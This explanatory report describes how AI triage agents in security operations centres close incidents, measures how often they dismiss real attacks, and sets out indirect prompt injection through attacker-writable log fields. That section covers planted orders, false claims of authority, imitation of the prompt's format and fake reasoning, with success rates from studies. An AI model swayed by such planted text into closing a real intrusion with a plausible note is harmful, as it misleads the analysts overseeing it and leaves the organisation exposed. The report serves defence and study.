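# How manipulated AI security agents falsely close or downgrade incidents, and how to detect it

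## How is a security incident closed, and which AI agents can close one?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that receives and investigates an organisation's security alerts. Most alerts are harmless, so much of the team's work is identifying harmless alerts and closing them. Software makers now sell triage agents, built on language models, that do this work. A triage agent reads an alert, looks up related information and decides whether the alert is harmless. In some products, it then closes the alert without waiting for a person.

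Attackers write some of the text that an AI security agent reads, such as parts of the records left by sign-in attempts, web requests and phishing emails. If that text sways the agent, it can record a real intrusion as a false alarm and give a plausible reason. The harm depends on what closing an incident involves and which agents are allowed to do it.

### From log line to closed case

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work of a SOC into detection, analysis and response. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, sort incoming alerts and pass the serious ones to tier 2 for deeper investigation. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for threats that raised no alert. AI triage agents mostly do tier 1 work.

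Suppose an intruder tries one common password on several hundred of a company's accounts (password spraying), and it works on one of them. The company's sign-in system logs the time, account name, network address and user agent of every attempt. The user agent is the text a browser or script sends to identify itself, so the intruder's software could have put almost anything in it. A field whose content an outsider or intruder can choose is called an attacker-writable field.

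The log lines go to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation, searches them and raises alerts. A detection rule there finds many failures followed by a success and raises an alert. An hour later, another detection rule raises an alert because somebody has set up a suspicious forwarding rule in the same account's mailbox. Both alerts concern one account, so the software groups them into a case, the record that holds related alerts for investigation. Microsoft and ServiceNow call this record an incident, and many teams call it a ticket.

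Next, a person or an agent investigates. The alert alone seldom shows whether the attack is real, so the investigator has to find out whether anyone has seen the address before, whether the employee is travelling and what the account did afterwards. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how one product does this. By default, the agent starts five minutes after the alert so that late events can arrive. It makes an initial assessment from the alert's details and metadata, and if it rates the alert as low risk, it stops there. That verdict rests on the alert's own details, which an intruder has the best chance of shaping. For other alerts, the agent checks addresses, domains and file hashes against Google's threat intelligence, looks up when they first and last appeared in the customer's systems, reconstructs which process started which, and plans further searches based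 on what it has found. A run takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

The investigation ends with a recorded verdict, called the disposition. "True positive" means a real attack. "False positive" means the rule or its data was wrong, and "benign positive" means the rule correctly spotted something suspicious that turned out to be expected, such as a penetration test. After a true positive, the response begins, often through SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which manages cases and runs automated steps such as disabling an account. Vendors call a scripted sequence of these steps a playbook. After either of the harmless verdicts, a person or software closes the case, and analysts no longer have to work on it.

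Automatic closing is older than language models. Microsoft suggests using fixed automation rules to remove the easiest incidents from the queue as they arrive. Such a rule compares fields with values an engineer set in advance. A triage agent interprets the fields as language, so it can handle cases nobody foresaw, but the wording of a log entry can now influence the outcome.

### What a closure writes to the record

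Technically, closing an incident means editing a few fields. Microsoft documents these fields separately for Sentinel, its SIEM, and Defender, its detection and response suite. Google Cloud's *Resolve and close cases* describes them for Google Security Operations (SecOps), and Google's *Enum Reason*, a reference page for programmers, lists the possible reasons for closing a case. ServiceNow's *Close security incidents* covers a widely used case system that takes in alerts from other companies' products.

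| | Microsoft Sentinel | Microsoft Defender | Google SecOps | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | New, Active, Closed | Active, In progress, Resolved | Open, Closed | Review, then Closed |
| Disposition | Mandatory: true positive, benign positive, false positive (wrong logic), false positive (wrong data), undetermined | True positive; informational, expected activity; false positive; "not set" by default | Reason: malicious, not malicious, maintenance, unspecified | Close code: investigation completed, threat mitigated, patched vulnerability, invalid vulnerability, not resolved, false positive |
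| Further detail | None | Type of threat or activity | Root cause | Closed by, date and time closed |
| Written reason | Comment | Resolution note | Comment on the "case wall" | Close notes |

A case has a severity and an owner from the start, and anyone with editing rights can change either at any point. In Defender, a case takes the highest severity among its alerts until someone overrides it, and its single owner is a user or a group. Lowering the severity leaves the case open but moves it down the queue, while merging it into another case removes it as a separate item.

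The written reason, or resolution note, is the only field that records why the closer thought the case was finished, so anyone who later wonders about a closure will start there. When an AI agent closes the case, it also writes this note.

A single closure can also affect more than the alert that prompted it. Resolving a case in Defender resolves every active alert linked to it, so if a wrong verdict on the password spray closes the case, the mailbox alert is resolved too. In ServiceNow, closing a parent incident cancels the response tasks of its child incidents and closes any child that has no other kind of task left. Google lets an analyst select up to 50 cases and close them together with one reason. A closure in one product can also close an incident in another. ServiceNow's *Automate incident updates and closures* describes an option that closes the matching Defender incident whenever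 the ServiceNow record closes, and another that translates the close code into Defender's classification. With both switched on, a wrong verdict in ServiceNow closes the Defender incident and sets its classification.

ServiceNow blocks the closure of a security incident while any post-incident review assessment is incomplete, although a user can cancel the assessment. Defender's activity log records every change to a case, whether a person or the system made it.

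### Which agents may close a case

Microsoft's product has the clearest permission to close alerts. The Security Alert Triage Agent, previously the Phishing Triage Agent, starts automatically when a supported alert appears. Microsoft says that if the agent judges the alert a false alarm, it classifies the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the alert malicious, it classifies the alert as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. By May 2026, the version for emails that users report as phishing was generally available, while the versions for cloud and identity alerts were in preview. The supported identity alerts include password sprays, accounts compromised after a spray, and suspicious inbox rules, which cover both alerts in the example above.

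When the agent marks a harmless email as malicious, an analyst spends a few minutes on it and will probably notice the error, but nobody reviews a malicious email that the agent marks as harmless. That email is one of many the agent resolves automatically, since Microsoft says more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false positives. Without the agent, a human would not necessarily review these reports either, because Defender has a built-in rule that resolves user-reported phishing alerts without an agent investigation. Customers have to switch this rule off before the agent can access those alerts.

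Two smaller companies close alerts in a similar way. Expel, which monitors customers' systems, lets its AI close some identity alerts as benign. Expel's *View Your Auto-Closed Identity Alerts* tells customers how to recognise these alerts from the closing comment. Intezer can set Defender alerts to "False Positive" and "Resolved" based on its own analysis, if the customer's settings allow it.

A more common design separates the verdict from the closure. Google's triage agent returns a disposition, a confidence level and an explanation, and a playbook determines what happens next. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* gives an example playbook that sends an alert to a "Close Alert" step if the agent judges it a false positive with high confidence, and to an analyst if the confidence is low or medium. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* describes a more cautious playbook, which pauses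 for an analyst to choose whether to escalate or close. The same agent's verdict can therefore close a case without an analyst at one company and only advise an analyst at another. The agent is widely used, and TechInformed reports Google's figure that it has investigated more than 5 million alerts.

CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI similarly issues a verdict, a confidence score and a recommendation, and the customer's criteria and playbooks determine whether to escalate, close or route the alert. When it launched the feature, CrowdStrike (2025) called this "bounded autonomy", with the customer setting when and how automated actions occur. Torq, an automation company, takes no action after triage until the customer has mapped verdicts to actions. For a false positive, Torq suggests taking no action. The alert then never becomes a case, so if the AI mistakes a real attack for a false positive, the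 intruder benefits as much as if the alert had been closed.

Splunk's documentation contradicts itself about whether its AI SOC analyst can close alerts. Splunk writes in the setup guide that the agent "never changes any fields on your behalf", but further down it shows administrators a setting that lets the agent close findings (Splunk's word for alerts) that it identifies as benign positives. Splunk gave nearly the same assurance for the earlier version 8.6, in which the agent only made recommendations, so the sentence is probably out of date.

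ServiceNow's closing agent acts on a user's request. It normally drafts a post-incident analysis, closing notes and a close code, and the user approves or revises each before it reaches the record, according to ServiceNow's *Security incident wrap up generator AI agent* (last updated in August 2026). If the user explicitly asks to close the incident as a false positive, the agent does so immediately and skips the analysis and approvals. False-positive closures therefore get the fewest checks, although they most need a second look. By default, a person still makes the request. But ServiceNow announced a range of AI "specialists" in May 2026 that can triage a security incident autonomously, as Fortune (2026) reported. The closing agent has a setting, off by default, that lets these specialists use it, so the request could come from another agent if the setting is on.

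Palo Alto Networks makes the broadest claim, stating on its product page, *AI is making adversaries 100x faster*, that its Cortex AgentiX agents "independently resolve incidents" and that customers define which actions need approval. The company's *Agentic Assistant* guide describes the Case Investigation agent more modestly, as a partner that works beside the analyst.

Other agents only advise. *Gravwell AI Security Agents Have One Hard Limit* (Smith, 2026) describes an alert triage agent that Gravwell, a maker of log-analysis software, released in September 2026. The agent runs a restricted set of queries and writes a plan for the person on call. At Elastic, whose SOC uses the company's own agents, a person closes the case, but Elastic reports that its analysts can now double-check the AI's summary and close the case in one step. The decision is formally the analyst's, but how much of a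 safeguard it provides depends on how carefully the analyst checks.

### How many SOCs use such agents

Both recent surveys come from companies that sell AI agents for SOCs. The research firm ViB questioned 250 IT and security professionals for Prophet Security's survey, published in August 2026. Of these, 40% use AI in daily SOC work, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have no plans to use it (Davison, 2026, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*). In Dropzone AI's survey, 39% of respondents have AI in full production and 39% use it for autonomous investigations (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*).

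The agreement at around 40% is encouraging, but companies that sell agents benefit from a high number, and people who answer surveys about AI in the SOC may be unusually interested in it. The percentages also include any use of AI, even an agent that only summarises alerts for a human, so the share of SOCs that let an agent close alerts unsupervised could be a good deal smaller.

The surveys do explain why a SOC would let an AI agent do this. Prophet's respondents leave 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a material security incident. Dropzone puts the uninvestigated share at 55%. The figures differ enough that both should be treated as rough, but in either case many alerts go uninvestigated. A triage agent that sometimes errs may still catch attacks that the SOC would otherwise have missed. The drawback is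 that a wrongly closed alert, unlike an ignored one, is recorded as investigated with nothing found.

### False closures, induced and honest

A language model receives its instructions and the data it analyses as one stream of text. The operator's instructions to judge the alert come first, followed by log lines, emails and command lines. Developers train models to treat this data as material to analyse, but the right wording can sometimes override that learned habit. Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by steering a model through text in the data it reads, without access to its instructions. The attacker puts the text in a field they can write to and waits for the agent to fetch it. The text may tell the agent what to conclude. It may instead be a cover story, which gives no instruction but offers a false innocent explanation, such as that the sign-ins belong to a scheduled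 test.

The damage comes from the agent's rights. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate rights that is led to use them for someone without those rights. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept its usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user with no right to change those records told the compiler to save debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote them. A triage agent with closing rights is in much the same position. The intruder in the example can't close cases because they have no account in the case system, but the agent can close them and reads text that the intruder writes.

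A false closure is the closing of a case that contains a real attack, whatever the cause. If the agent closes the password-spray case because the employee travels a lot and the successful sign-in looked like one more trip, that is an honest mistake that nobody tried to cause. If it closes the case because the intruder filled the user agent field with a claim that the company was testing its own sign-in page, that is an induced closure, meaning a closure caused by content an attacker placed where the agent would read it. The attacker intends an induced closure, but the agent may be following its instructions as well as it can in both situations, and the status, disposition and owner may be the same.

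A closure is induced only if the verdict would have been different without the text planted in the log. The agent might have ignored the intruder's claim and closed the case because of the employee's travels, in which case the manipulation failed and the intruder was lucky. None of the fields filled in at closure records whether the planted text changed the verdict.

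## How often are real attacks closed when nobody manipulates the agent?

In tests, triage agents close many real attacks even when no attacker manipulates them. A benchmark published in October 2026 tested five common ways of organising an agent built on an older model, and every version closed at least 40% of the attack alerts. A month later, in a test on a simulated company, a current model left no alert open for almost a third of the detected attacks. Anyone measuring how many false closures an attacker can induce has to subtract these mistakes first.

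### Five versions of one agent

A triage process's miss rate is the share of attack alerts it closes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH to measure this rate. In this test, an agent receives a single alert and has to find the rest of the evidence itself.

The researchers took four days of logs from a public dataset that marks which events belong to an attack. They replayed the logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts as they would on a working network. They sampled 1,247 of these alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity. For each alert, the agent could search the SIEM for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the logs, count how often something had happened and look for unusual patterns. It then escalated or dismissed the alert, and the researchers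 compared its decision with a label that it couldn't see.

They tested five common ways of organising such an agent. All five used the same search tools and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Version | How it reaches a verdict | Most searches allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 3 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | about 51% |
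| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 | 70.2% |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest version, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed far more attacks, partly because its review stage reversed many correct escalations.

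GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may well do better. The agent's design also matters a great deal. With the same model and alerts, the researchers' own design, in which separate agents challenge and judge each verdict, missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

The attack alerts also covered a narrow range of activity. Of the 225, 220 came from scans of a website for hidden directories and for weaknesses in WordPress, the publishing software. Two of the other five came from an intruder gaining extra rights on a machine. A busy analyst might reasonably close a single scanning alert, because public websites are scanned all the time. The 40% is therefore mostly a miss rate for the early, noisy stage of an attack, and it doesn't show how often the same agent would close something like the password spray, where the intruder has already got in.

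Still, these alerts could be distinguished from harmless ones. Nearly all of them came from two Wazuh rules that fire when a web server rejects requests, and in this sample neither rule fired on ordinary activity. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught about 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents saw one alert at a time and couldn't have known this in advance, but an engineer who had watched the network for a month probably would have known.

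Evidence from working SOCs is thinner. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on several thousand investigations collected from companies' SOCs. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. At picking out the alerts that needed action, a single agent scored 0.66 with search tools and 0.61 without tools. Direct-Prompt scored 0.744 on ALERT-BENCH, so real data doesn't seem to make the task easier. However, an F1 score alone can't show how much of the shortfall comes from missed attacks.

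*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a much better result, from a prototype triage agent that missed no attacks. This result deserves little weight because the test had only six synthetic alerts, four of which were attacks. An agent that misses 40% of attacks would still catch all four about one time in eight.

### How an empty search becomes a closure

Tsegai and colleagues also read the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations to find out where the agents went wrong. The clearest pattern involved searches that returned no results.

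The agents tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, but a search can also find nothing after a real attack. Suppose an alert reports a strange request to a web server, and the agent searches the SIEM for other activity from the same address in the following hour and finds none. The agent may have searched the wrong period or the wrong field, or the attacker may have moved to another address. The request may also have been a single scan that left no other trace, in which case the alert is the only evidence there will ever be.

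ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. The corresponding rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. By contrast, the share of harmless alerts that the agents closed differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between the two conditions.

This correlation may arise partly because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognise anyway, but a comparison between two of the versions suggests that this doesn't fully explain it. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they performed about equally well, with Direct-Prompt escalating 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often. Hiding search results from an agent at random and checking whether it closes more attacks would settle the question,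 but nobody has run that experiment.

Searching for longer didn't reliably help either. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. An agent that keeps looking in the wrong places seems to become more likely to conclude that there is nothing to find.

Agents keep closing alerts when they find no records because most alerts are harmless, so these closures are usually correct. Across the five versions, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in a closure. Of those closures, 937 were correct and the other 211 (about 18%) dismissed real attacks.

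The number of searches agents ran before closing an alert differed by at most 25% from the number they ran before escalating one, and in four of the five versions the agent had found less before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation. Closing an alert would seem to call for more investigation, since analysts check escalations but may never look at a closure. None of the five designs required this, so it may be fairly easy to improve.

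### Attacks that vanish from the queue

ALERT-BENCH counts alerts, but SOC teams care about attacks, and one attack can raise several alerts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted both alerts and attacks, using newer models.

Canale built a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its systems. It has 200 employees with 343 devices, 23 services running on 166 machines, and 35 kinds of log that record about 415,000 events a day in total. Canale's software injects 26 types of attack, including stolen accounts, insiders abusing emergency access, and services reading far more data than usual. It also injects harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an outage. Because the software generates every event, Canale knows which ones belong to an attack.

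The triage test covered two simulated days, with scoring after a 12-hour warm-up. No attacker planted any text. Canale made the test harder by including late-arriving logs, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, so that plenty of legitimate behaviour looked new. Detection software combined weak signals about the same person or machine into alerts, which detected 39 of the 73 attacks. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the employee's role, usual hours and on-call status. The system closed any alert that the model judged benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

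| Triage | False alarms left per day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | none | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without search tools, Gemini 4 and the cheaper flash-lite each removed about 90% of the false alarms. But Gemini 4 also removed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and flash-lite did so for 17. When Gemini 4 could run its own searches, it kept alerts for three more attacks but left analysts almost three times as many false alarms.

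The models closed real attacks because they judged the relevant evidence harmless, not because they made evidence up. Neither model ever cited an event that wasn't in the material it received, and when the alert was a real attack, most of the events cited belonged to that attack. Background information helped. With facts about employees and services, flash-lite left 30% of all 73 attacks visible to analysts, compared with 21% without them.

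The test was a single two-day run with only 39 attacks, so Gemini 4's true loss rate could easily be below 20% or above 45%. Canale also ran Gemini 4 at low reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have given different results. The simulated company keeps almost perfect logs, which real companies don't, so the models may have had better evidence than they would in practice.

### Why a closure rate hides the problem

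Companies that sell triage agents typically report how many alerts the agents close or how often their verdicts are right. Both figures can be high even when an agent wrongly closes a large share of real attacks.

On ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt gave the right verdict on about 93% of alerts and raised only one false alarm, yet it closed 40% of the attack alerts. The gap between overall accuracy and the share of attacks caught is wider in a real SOC, where attacks are rarer. Wei and colleagues cite research that puts the share of alerts that are false alarms near 99%, although industry reports put it at 40–45%. If 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and an agent closes 40 of those attacks along with every harmless alert, 99.6% of its 9,940 closures are correct. A manager who checked 100 of those closures at random would probably find no mistakes.

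The miss rate is much better because it covers only attack alerts, but it can still mislead. If an intrusion raises three alerts and the agent closes two, an analyst who opens the third can still discover the whole intrusion, whereas an intrusion that raises only one alert disappears from the queue when the agent closes it. In one of Canale's other set-ups, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events without losing any attacks, because every attack had another alert that stayed open.

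Canale therefore counts "lost cases", meaning detected attacks that triage leaves with no alert. (A "case" here is an attack, whether or not anyone has opened a record for it.) A SOC should want to know this number, but it is hard to get because a SOC, unlike a simulation, has no full list of the attacks that took place. It normally learns of a lost case only from something else, such as a later alert, a customer's complaint or a ransom note.

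Fields in the alert can also be wrong before the agent sees them. Intezer, whose software closes alerts, reports in The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) that in 2025 it scanned the memory of customers' machines in response to about 82,000 alerts and found roughly 2,600 active infections. On 51% of the infected machines, the security software had already reported the threat as dealt with. An agent that closes such an alert because it reads "malware detected, threat quarantined" is reasoning correctly from a false statement.

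Intezer sells memory scanning, so it benefits from the conclusion that other evidence can't be trusted. The scanned machines also weren't a random sample. In the same data, Intezer traced nearly 1% of real incidents to alerts at the lowest severity levels, which suggests that ignoring minor alerts means missing some real attacks. It estimates this as about one real threat a week for a customer of average size. Both figures are Intezer's own, but the risk of ignoring minor alerts doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

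### The same attacks slip through each time

If unmanipulated agents made mistakes independently of one another, two agents that each missed 40% of attacks would together miss only 16%, because the second would catch 60% of the attacks the first missed.

In the ALERT-BENCH results, the five versions' mistakes weren't independent. If they had been, the miss rates suggest that about nine of the 225 attack alerts would have been missed by all five versions and about four would have been caught by all five. The actual counts were 26 and 32, because some attacks were easy or hard for every version.

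Twenty of the 26 alerts came from the WordPress scan. Tsegai and colleagues checked whether such alerts were indistinguishable from ordinary activity by looking for harmless log lines that were identical except for the time and process number. Only two of the 26 had such a match. The other 24 had at least some difference that the agents could have used, but all five versions still closed them.

Repeating the investigation with the same model therefore helps less than one would hope. Self-Consistency, which runs ReAct three times and takes a vote, missed slightly more attacks than a single run of ReAct. Canale reran flash-lite on all 169 alerts from the simulated company, with the model's output set to be least random, and got the same verdict on every one. Gemini 4 did vary between runs.

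The five versions didn't all escalate the same attacks, though. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 (88%) were escalated by at least one version, compared with 60% for the best version alone. A SOC could run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them does, but it would then also have to handle 143 harmless alerts from this sample, instead of the one it would get from Direct-Prompt alone.

An attacker can benefit from shared mistakes without manipulating anything. If an agent reliably closes a certain type of attack, an intruder who happens to use that type will get through at every company that runs the same agent.

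### How often people make the same mistake

These results don't show that agents are worse than human analysts. Neither Tsegai and colleagues nor Canale had people triage the same alerts, so there is no human miss rate to compare with the 40% or the 31%. The human miss rate certainly isn't zero, because SOCs leave many alerts uninvestigated and miss any attacks among them.

*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article about how much autonomy AI investigators should have, reports that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without a hint. The ratio doesn't show how many attacks either group missed, and both numbers may be small. But it suggests that analysts who review an agent's wrong verdict can do worse than analysts who get no verdict. This is a concern for products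 in which the agent recommends a closure and a person approves it.

The breach of the phone software maker 3CX in March 2023 shows how people can dismiss true alerts for much the same reason as the agents in ALERT-BENCH. At the time, 3CX had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million daily users, according to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023). Attackers had inserted malicious code into its desktop app, which 3CX then distributed to customers with its valid digital signature.

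On 22 March, the security company SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in detections of the app. These were behavioural detections, which respond to what a program does rather than recognising a known malicious file. SentinelOne's software blocked and quarantined the app. Customers asked about the alerts on 3CX's forum the same day, and TechTarget reported that the forum's moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne. One customer suggested that 3CX ask SentinelOne whether the alerts were false positives. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023) recounts that a 3CX representative replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call and invited the customer to post whatever they found out themselves.

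3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company had run the app through VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with dozens of antivirus programs. According to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said the scan found no threat in the app, so 3CX considered the alert a false positive. The company checked again a few days later and got the same result.

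This is the same problem as the empty search. A clean scan of a new malicious file shows that antivirus programs don't recognise it yet, which is expected if the attack is new. SentinelOne had detected suspicious behaviour by the program, and a file scan couldn't refute that. Repeating the scan added very little because it ran the same check against mostly the same sources.

Galea also said that such alerts aren't unusual for internet phone apps, so experience suggested a false alarm too. Commercial pressure favoured the same conclusion, because there is a strong temptation to decide that a true alert is false when it stops people from working. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a customer who complained that the company's security software had shut down their call centre for a day by blocking the app. The block was correct, though the story comes from a vendor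 advertising its own product.

On 29 March, a week after the spike began, security researchers published their findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that the signed app was contacting the attackers' servers and installing more malicious programs. It also warned that in some cases the attackers were operating on victims' machines by hand. Galea said 3CX understood the extent of the breach only when CrowdStrike provided full details.

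The attackers disguised their malware as a trusted program, but the published accounts contain no sign that they planted anything to influence whoever read the alerts, so by that standard the mistake was an honest one. 3CX's forum now has a *Security / Anti Virus Alerts* section, where staff promise to take customers' alerts to the security company that raised them and report back.

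## How can text written by an attacker lead an agent to close a case?

Security software records what an intruder does, including any words the intruder chose. Those words can lead a triage agent to close an alert, as a hypothetical case illustrates.

### An alert on a stolen session

Suppose malware on a database engineer's laptop copies the token that keeps her signed in to her company's systems. An intruder uses the token to access those systems from another machine without entering a password. At 02:40, the intruder connects to a production server and runs a command that copies the customer table to a file. They include text in the command that doesn't change what it does but describes it as part of an approved emergency fix and gives a ticket number.

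The server logs the whole command line, because investigators need to know exactly what ran. A detection rule in the SIEM recognises the export, raises an alert and copies the command line into it. The triage agent then looks up some background and has this in front of it:

| Item | What the agent sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Large export from a customer database, high severity | SIEM |
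| Account | The database engineer | Sign-in system, based on the stolen token |
| Network address | One she hasn't used before | Network connection |
| Time | 02:40 | Server clock |
| Role and rota | Database engineer, on call this week | Staff records |
| Command line | Export of the customer table, with words about an approved emergency fix and a ticket number | The intruder |

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, make a similar distinction between fields in cloud logs. The provider generates some fields itself and copies others, such as file names and user agents, exactly as the client sent them. An attacker can write only the copied fields, but the provider's own fields can still mislead. Here the account field correctly identifies the token's owner, but someone else is using the token.

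Without the added words, the evidence is mixed. Being on call explains the hour, but nothing explains the new address or why anyone would need to copy the whole customer table. The added words explain both. Before accepting that explanation, the agent should look up the ticket and check that somebody else approved it before 02:40 and that it covers this export. It should also check whether the same session was active from another address. If it can't make these checks, it should escalate.

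### Why logs are hard to keep clean

Research on indirect prompt injection has mostly dealt with web pages and documents, where an attacker plants text and hopes that an agent will open it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that attackers don't have to rely on this with logs, because the attack itself delivers the text. A web request that probes a site for weaknesses leaves a log entry, and the sender can include text meant for the agent in that request without needing an account.

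Errors are useful to an attacker for the same reason. *LogJack* (2026) explains that applications typically log the input that caused an error along with the error message. Blocking a request doesn't necessarily help, because its text can stay in a log that an agent reads later. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes demonstrations of this.

An attacker's text can also stay in stored logs until an analyst asks a model about them, as Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They split planted text across several log entries, which defeats a filter that checks each entry separately. The model reads the entries together and can reassemble the text.

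Text that an attacker plants in a log may not reach the agent intact, or at all. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose faults in IT systems and ran on the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On a test social network, their tool sent 120 requests and produced 29 records containing the planted text. On a hotel-booking site, they could write only to the web address, and the encoding of special characters garbled the text enough that the agent sometimes ignored it. An online shop kept so many other records that the agent sometimes never opened a planted one. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* set out to catalogue which attacker-controlled fields reach a working SIEM intact. In the stolen-session example, the intruder's text reaches the agent more easily because the detection rule copies the command line straight into the alert.

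The obvious remedy is to remove fields an attacker can write to before the agent sees them. Pasquini and colleagues took a similar approach, replacing user-typed text with neutral labels, such as numbered user names. This stopped every attack in their tests and barely affected the agents' work, because diagnosing a fault rarely depends on what a user typed.

A SOC can't copy this as easily, because the command line is the best evidence that somebody exported the customer table. If the software blanked that field, the agent would have little beyond the rule's short description to show what the engineer's account did on a server she looks after, and might have less reason to escalate.

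Older defences against log tampering don't help much either. Traditional log injection uses special characters to forge entries or cut them short, and developers stop it by enforcing a strict format. The intruder's words about an emergency fix are valid text in a valid field, so they pass the format check.

### Direct instructions

The crudest approach is to plant an instruction in a log field, such as one telling the model to disregard its task and label the event harmless. The attack works if the model treats that text as a command from its operator. Developers counter this by marking off the log fields in the prompt and telling the model that everything inside them is data. This rule suits the attack well because log fields should never contain instructions to the model.

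Blunt orders rarely work on recent models. Pandey and Bhujang added them to records of attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to classify each record. It never labelled one benign, even without the rule about data. Encoding the order failed too. Canale got similar results with Gemini 4 and flash-lite. An order can also backfire, because ordinary command lines don't contain instructions to a security analyst. Gemini 4 rated some alerts as malicious after Canale added such text.

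This resistance may depend on how the attack is worded. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model can resist a planted instruction in two ways. It can recognise that the text came from an outside source, which works whatever the wording, or it can recognise a familiar attack from its training, which may fail when the wording changes. Their experiments suggest that models rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks.

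### Claimed authority

An intruder can also pose as someone with authority instead of giving an order. In the stolen-session example, the added text might appear to be a remark from the SOC's administrator that the security team had already cleared this activity. A model fooled this way has mistaken the intruder's words for the administrator's.

Ye and colleagues investigated how models identify who is speaking in a prompt. Hidden tags mark each passage's source, such as the user or a tool. The researchers placed identical text under different tags and trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from the model's internal activity. They then put text written in the style of a user's request under the tag for tool output, which is where the results of an agent's log searches would appear. On four open models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76–88% that this was user text.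 Simply stating that a passage came from the user had a similar effect. The models seem to identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds.

Telling the model to treat fields as data helps only partly, because that rule is just one cue about the text's source and competes with the text's wording. When Pandey and Bhujang labelled the fields and told GPT-4o-mini that their contents were untrusted, false claims of authority got 15% of attacks labelled benign, down from 68%. They think the model still detects the attack when it is misled this way, but gives it less weight because an apparent authority has vouched for the activity.

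### Imitating the system's own format

The text the model reads has markers that separate the instructions, the log fields and sometimes an earlier analysis. An intruder can fill a log field with text that looks like the end of the log followed by a finished verdict. The model then misidentifies where the evidence ends and may treat the intruder's verdict as part of the analysis.

The rule about data is weak here because it covers only text inside the fields, and this text appears to be outside them. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, imitation succeeded 17% of the time with or without the rule. When they asked for a summary instead, the model rarely called the event benign outright, but it often left out the attack or played it down. One summary described an obvious SQL injection (an attempt to smuggle database commands into a web request) as routine traffic.

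The normal fix for this problem in other programs is to alter special characters so that no field can contain a working marker. This stops exact copies of the marker but may not stop lookalikes, because a language model can respond to text that only resembles the marker.

Ye and colleagues found that agents follow an attacker's order more often when it comes with text imitating the model's private reasoning. They asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden order to upload a secret file. The order alone worked 0–2% of the time on most models. With fake reasoning added in the model's own style, it worked 56–70% of the time.

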